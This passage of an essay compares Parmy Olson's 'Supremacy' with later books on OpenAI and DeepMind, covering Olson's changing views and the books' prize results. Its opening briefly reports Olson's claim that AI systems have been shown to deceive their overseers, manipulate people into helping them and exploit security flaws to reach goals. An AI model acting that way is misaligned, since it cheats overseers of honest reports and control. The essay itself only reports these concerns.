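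Seven months later, she thought the evidence had arrived. Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, had warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon and published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down their most advanced research. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) complained that Amodei had not gone far enough. She wrote that events of the past few months had shown AI systems can deceive their overseers, manipulate people into helping them and exploit security flaws to reach a goal. She concluded that the dangers of trying to build superintelligent models "may simply be too great".

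She argued that if Amodei really agreed with Coxon, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially its work on AI that can create its own successors. Her main precedent was the voluntary moratorium that leading biologists called on certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974. She rejected Amodei's most concrete proposal, to have outside auditors work inside AI companies, because she said it put off the problem.

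This was a large change from 2024, when Olson had treated fear of extinction mainly as a distraction. Now she was criticising the head of an AI company for not acting on it. She also came close to repeating Price's argument by citing Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. She had changed her mind because of evidence of what the systems had done, which was the sort of reason she had asked for in February.

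Her view of the companies changed much less. She still thought Amodei tended to exaggerate, and she noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both hidden details of how their models process information for competitive reasons, which made the models harder to monitor. In another 2026 column, she had written that Anthropic's latest fundraising would increase the pressure to put growth before safety. This applies the argument of *Supremacy* to a different danger. The same motives that had made her suspicious of the companies' warnings in 2024 gave her a reason in 2026 to think they could not handle what they were warning about.

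Olson also still writes about present harms, and in one column she asked whether the jobs that survive AI will be worth doing. But in the September column she took up, at least for the most advanced systems, the question that Huminski said the book had not asked. She suggested that Anthropic could be extremely valuable without building superintelligence if it concentrated on helping customers use the models it already had, in "the more boring role of IT provider".

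## How it compares with other books on OpenAI and DeepMind

Olson could revise her opinions in her column, but *Supremacy* stops in early 2024. The text was finalised that March, a few months after she remembers finishing it, according to *The two men who created artificial intelligence*, a review in the New Zealand business publication NBR. The book therefore doesn't cover the Chinese company DeepSeek or the start-up later founded by Mira Murati, who appears in it as OpenAI's head of research and product development. Authors who wrote about the same companies afterwards had more material, and some had much better access to the founders. How much of Olson's account was new in 2024 depends on what earlier authors had already reported.

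### What was new in 2024

Before Olson's book, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz had told much of the early history of OpenAI and DeepMind in *Genius Makers* (2021), including how both companies began and Google's purchase of DeepMind. His central character is Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on neural networks when most computer scientists had given up on them. Metz follows Hinton and his colleagues into the big technology companies.

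*Genius Makers* came out in March 2021, two months before Olson's Wall Street Journal article on DeepMind's failed attempt to leave Google and twenty months before ChatGPT. Writing later, Olson could show what happened to both companies after they took money from large tech companies, and her argument about control depends on that history.

Altman's early career was more familiar than DeepMind's history. Price wrote that the essentials of his story were "by now, well known": he dropped out of Stanford at 19 to found a start-up, which failed, but he impressed Paul Graham, whom he succeeded in 2014 as head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Price also found Olson's explanation of Google's slowness conventional, though convincing. But readers knew Altman's story mainly from newspapers and magazines. In 2025, Publishers Weekly's review of Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* still described it as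 the first major biography of him. Olson had at least put the familiar material in one place, alongside the history of DeepMind.

Pan Macmillan went too far in advertising the story as "untold". Olson had told part of it in 2021, and Price's readers evidently knew much of the rest. Her comparison of the two companies was more original. Hiltzik likened the book to Plutarch's *Parallel Lives*, which pairs eminent Greeks with eminent Romans. Later biographers each chose one founder, so *Supremacy* is still unusual in covering both.

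Hiltzik also preferred Olson's portrayal of Elon Musk to the one in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography. He wrote that Musk's "fundamental jerkitude" comes across much more vividly in Olson's book, and he called Isaacson an adoring biographer. Olson had the easier job, since she needed Musk mostly for his quarrels over AI, while Isaacson had to account for his whole life. Isaacson had also spent two years following Musk around, but Hiltzik clearly did not think this access had made Isaacson a better judge of him.

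### Four later books

Two books about Altman and OpenAI appeared in 2025. Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote *The Optimist*, and Karen Hao, a journalist who had covered OpenAI since 2019, wrote *Empire of AI*. In 2026, Sebastian Mallaby, a former Financial Times journalist now at the Council on Foreign Relations, published *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, followed in October with *The AGI Chronicles*.

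| Book | Access | Central figures | View of the founders | Danger emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson, *Supremacy* (2024) | Former employees of both companies | Altman and Hassabis | Well-meaning, but unable to keep control | Present harms |
| Hagey, *The Optimist* (2025) | More than 250 interviews, some with Altman | Altman | Brilliant and contradictory | An AI "arms race", plus present harms |
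| Hao, *Empire of AI* (2025) | About 300 interviews, without OpenAI's cooperation | Altman and his company | Altman is ruthlessly ambitious | Present harms, especially to workers |
| Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* (2026) | Over 30 hours with Hassabis and 100 other interviews | Hassabis | Admiring, with some foreboding | Loss of control |
| Roose, *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) | More than 150 interviews | Feuding AI leaders | Their feuds drive the race | Rogue AI, at least in its publicity |

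The interview counts are hard to compare, because an hour with a founder and a call to a former classmate each count as one interview. Who talked and how freely matters more. Hagey could question Altman himself, but Publishers Weekly noted that he mostly equivocated when she asked about OpenAI's turn towards profit. She wanted to know whether OpenAI, which had originally hoped to prevent an arms race by sharing its software openly, had ended up starting one. That is close to the central question of *Supremacy*.

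Mallaby had the most access to a founder. He began talking to Hassabis in late 2022, according to Beauhurst's *Book review* (2026), so he could follow him through the years when ChatGPT forced Google to hurry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby Wins the Financial Times Business Book of the Year* says he also spoke to Hassabis's rivals, academic mentors, business partners and estranged co-founder. Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* (2026) called his book the most insightful portrait of Hassabis to date, which implies that it is more insightful than Olson's.

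It is probably the better portrait, but less clearly the better source on whether Google broke its promises to DeepMind, the accusation on which Price wanted Google's side. Hassabis was running Google's main AI laboratory throughout those conversations and had good reason to be tactful about his employer. The former employees in Olson's book could speak more freely, though some may have had grievances. Readers who want to judge the dispute can look for points on which the two groups agree.

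Hao's book suggests that Olson may have chosen the wrong pair of rivals. Publishers Weekly found little direct conflict between Altman and Hassabis in *Supremacy*. But Hao, quoted by John Lanchester in the London Review of Books, writes that Musk saw Hassabis as "a supervillain who needed to be stopped". Although the rivalry between the companies was real, it seems to have begun with Musk. Google already owned DeepMind when he and Altman started OpenAI, and Lanchester says that Musk's overriding obsession was to beat Google. Altman's first contribution to the contest was to recruit researchers.

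Hao also says more about the workers who label data, a subject Huminski had found *Supremacy* treated too briefly. Lanchester says Hao vividly describes how companies use poorly paid workers abroad to correct and adjust their models. Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires that take other people's labour and resources, so these workers are essential to her main argument in a way they are not to Olson's.

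The three earlier books all give considerable attention to present harms. Lanchester quotes Hagey, too, on models that invent facts and discriminate against women and minorities. The publicity for the 2026 books focuses more on losing control of AI. Penguin describes Hassabis as haunted by Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atom bomb, and warns that the technology may end up controlling him and the rest of humanity. Roose's book came out during a public argument about this danger. KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026), a radio item, began with the observation that the world seemed to be waking up to warnings that rogue AI could kill everyone.

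In 2024, by contrast, Pan Macmillan marketed *Supremacy* as a book about automation that would drain value from the economy, replace creative jobs and spread disinformation. Publishers' descriptions are a fair guide to what publishers expect readers to worry about, though a poor guide to what an author argues. By that measure, the market had moved towards Price's concerns by 2026, as had Olson.

### Altman and the cannibals

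Authors treat Altman very differently, and the clearest example is a joke by Paul Graham that Lanchester uses to compare the books about Altman. Graham wrote that if you parachuted Altman onto an island full of cannibals and came back in five years, he would be the king.

Graham made the joke in 2008, in an essay advising founders on raising money. Altman was then in his early twenties and running Loopt, a location-sharing app. Graham argued that investors like founders who will obviously succeed with or without them, and he used Altman as his example. In that context, the joke is a compliment about resilience. Lanchester puts it next to another of Graham's remarks, that Altman is "extremely good at becoming powerful", which is harder to take as simply affectionate.

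According to Lanchester, Hao uses the joke to illustrate unprincipled ambition so intense that it has "a tinge of sociopathy". He contrasts this with another author, who makes it sound light-hearted and essentially complimentary. He calls her only "she", after comparing Olson and Hagey, but the grammar suggests he means Hagey. He does not say how Olson treats the joke, but he describes *Supremacy* as "essentially positive about Altman", *The Optimist* as "more equivocal" and *Empire of AI* as "much more sceptical".

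Hagey's treatment, if it is hers, is closer to what Graham meant in 2008. But Hao can reasonably find the remark more worrying in hindsight, because a talent for coming out on top is useful in the founder of a small app company but potentially dangerous in the head of a company trying to build AGI. The joke alone can't show whether Altman uses that talent for good ends, so an author also needs evidence of what he did once he had power.

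Lanchester finds that one can also read much of this evidence in two ways. In one of his examples, Scarlett Johansson turned down OpenAI's request to voice ChatGPT, and the company then released a voice that sounded a lot like hers. Altman marked the launch by posting the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson had played an AI. OpenAI said it had cast another actor before approaching Johansson. Lanchester asks whether the episode was goofy or sinister and leaves the question open.

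He also points out that Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who all attended the meeting that led to OpenAI, later fell out with Altman. Each came to doubt that Altman believed what he had said about safety. Their doubts are more informative than Graham's joke because all three had worked with Altman on OpenAI, but they are not neutral witnesses, since all three went on to found competing AI companies.

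The trade reviewers had read *Supremacy* differently from Lanchester. Kirkus Reviews described a "gradual erosion" of the founders' idealism, and Publishers Weekly thought the book showed how quickly humanitarian ideals "devolve into brazen profit-seeking" in Silicon Valley. At first sight, these descriptions are hard to reconcile with an essentially positive book.

Lanchester was judging Olson's view of Altman's character, whereas the trade reviewers were describing what became of his plans. The two readings are compatible. A story about someone losing his ideals has to grant that he had some, so the more seriously Olson takes the loss, the kinder she must be about how Altman started out. Andrew Hill's summary, reprinted in Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*, combines both readings, partly excusing the men but condemning the result. He said that Altman and Hassabis had a vision of a world-altering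 technology but that corporate interests had "corralled" them.

The publisher's description on NetGalley, a site that gives reviewers advance copies, similarly mixes sympathy and criticism. It describes the two companies as struggling to use their technology for good while their chief executives cultivate "a religion" around building god-like machines. Readers with a low opinion of Altman will notice the sympathy more, while reviewers who expect the usual tale of visionary founders will notice the criticism.

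Timing also affects the comparison. Publishers Weekly reviewed *Supremacy* in June 2024, before *Empire of AI* made Olson look gentle by comparison. Lanchester could compare Olson's book with Hao's and knew of later events, including the Johansson episode and Sutskever's departure from OpenAI, both in May 2024, after Olson had finished her text. But timing explains only some of her mildness. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid", so his honesty was already in serious doubt while she could still make changes.

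If Hao is right about Altman, the OpenAI half of Olson's argument is weaker. In Olson's account, the need for Microsoft's money drew Altman away from his purpose. But if he mainly wanted power, he might have taken the same deal gladly, and his case would be weak evidence of what large companies do to idealists. The DeepMind half does not depend on Altman's character, and Hassabis's long effort to get away from Google is better evidence that at least one founder meant what he said.

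Penguin prints an endorsement from Olson for Hao's *Empire of AI*, a darker book than her own. She calls it "an epic exposé" of the "egos and uneasy compromises" behind OpenAI's rise and says it is full of dark details. "Uneasy compromises" would describe the subject of *Supremacy* equally well. The endorsement does not show that she shares Hao's opinion of Altman, but it would be strange to write if she wanted to defend him.

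### How the other books fared in prizes

Hao's *Empire of AI* won the National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction, according to Penguin Random House. Schaub, reporting for Kirkus Reviews, listed it among the 16 books on the 2025 longlist for the FT award, which did not include *The Optimist*. The judges left Hao off the shortlist and gave the award to Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine*, about Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

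Olson's success may have made things harder for Hao. Hill told Roell in November 2025 that the many AI books reminded him of the 2000s, when the judges kept receiving books on the financial crisis. He said good ones that arrived late suffered because a book on the same topic had already won or been listed. He did not mention Hao, but her subject overlapped heavily with the previous year's winner, while Nvidia was a new topic. Hao also had plenty of competition, since about half of the longlisted books were linked to technology. Several shortlisted books were about economic conflict between countries.

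Another possible explanation is that a panel of business people disliked Hao's hostility to the industry, but John Carreyrou won the same award for a book exposing the fraud at Theranos. Critics and business judges also look for different qualities, and Hao's two results are too few to show a bias on either side.

Standard Chartered, a bank, replaced Schroders as the award's sponsor in 2026. That year's longlist of 15 included the former winners William Cohan, Liaquat Ahamed and Mallaby (Roush, 2026, *Three previous winners make FT Business Book shortlist*). Three of the six finalists named in October were about AI: Mallaby's biography; Katrina Manson's *Project Maven*, on AI in warfare; and Carissa Véliz's *Prophecy*, a history of prediction from ancient oracles to AI (Roush, 2026, *FT announces shortlist for Business Book of the Year*). Roose was not a finalist.

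Mallaby won on 2 December, becoming the first author to win the award twice. His first win was in 2016, for a biography of Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Roula Khalaf praised the new book as a "wonderfully written and reported exploration" of one of AI's most influential pioneers, according to the announcement in Talking Biz News' *Mallaby becomes first two-time winner of FT Business Book of the Year*. The judges chose another book about DeepMind only two years after Olson's won, so an earlier winner on the same subject may hurt a book's chances but does not rule it out.

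They also did not mind that events had already made the book out of date. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become chairman, as Google struggled to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Mallaby's win was the third in a row for a book about the AI boom, after Olson's and Witt's, and the sixth in seven years for a book about technology.
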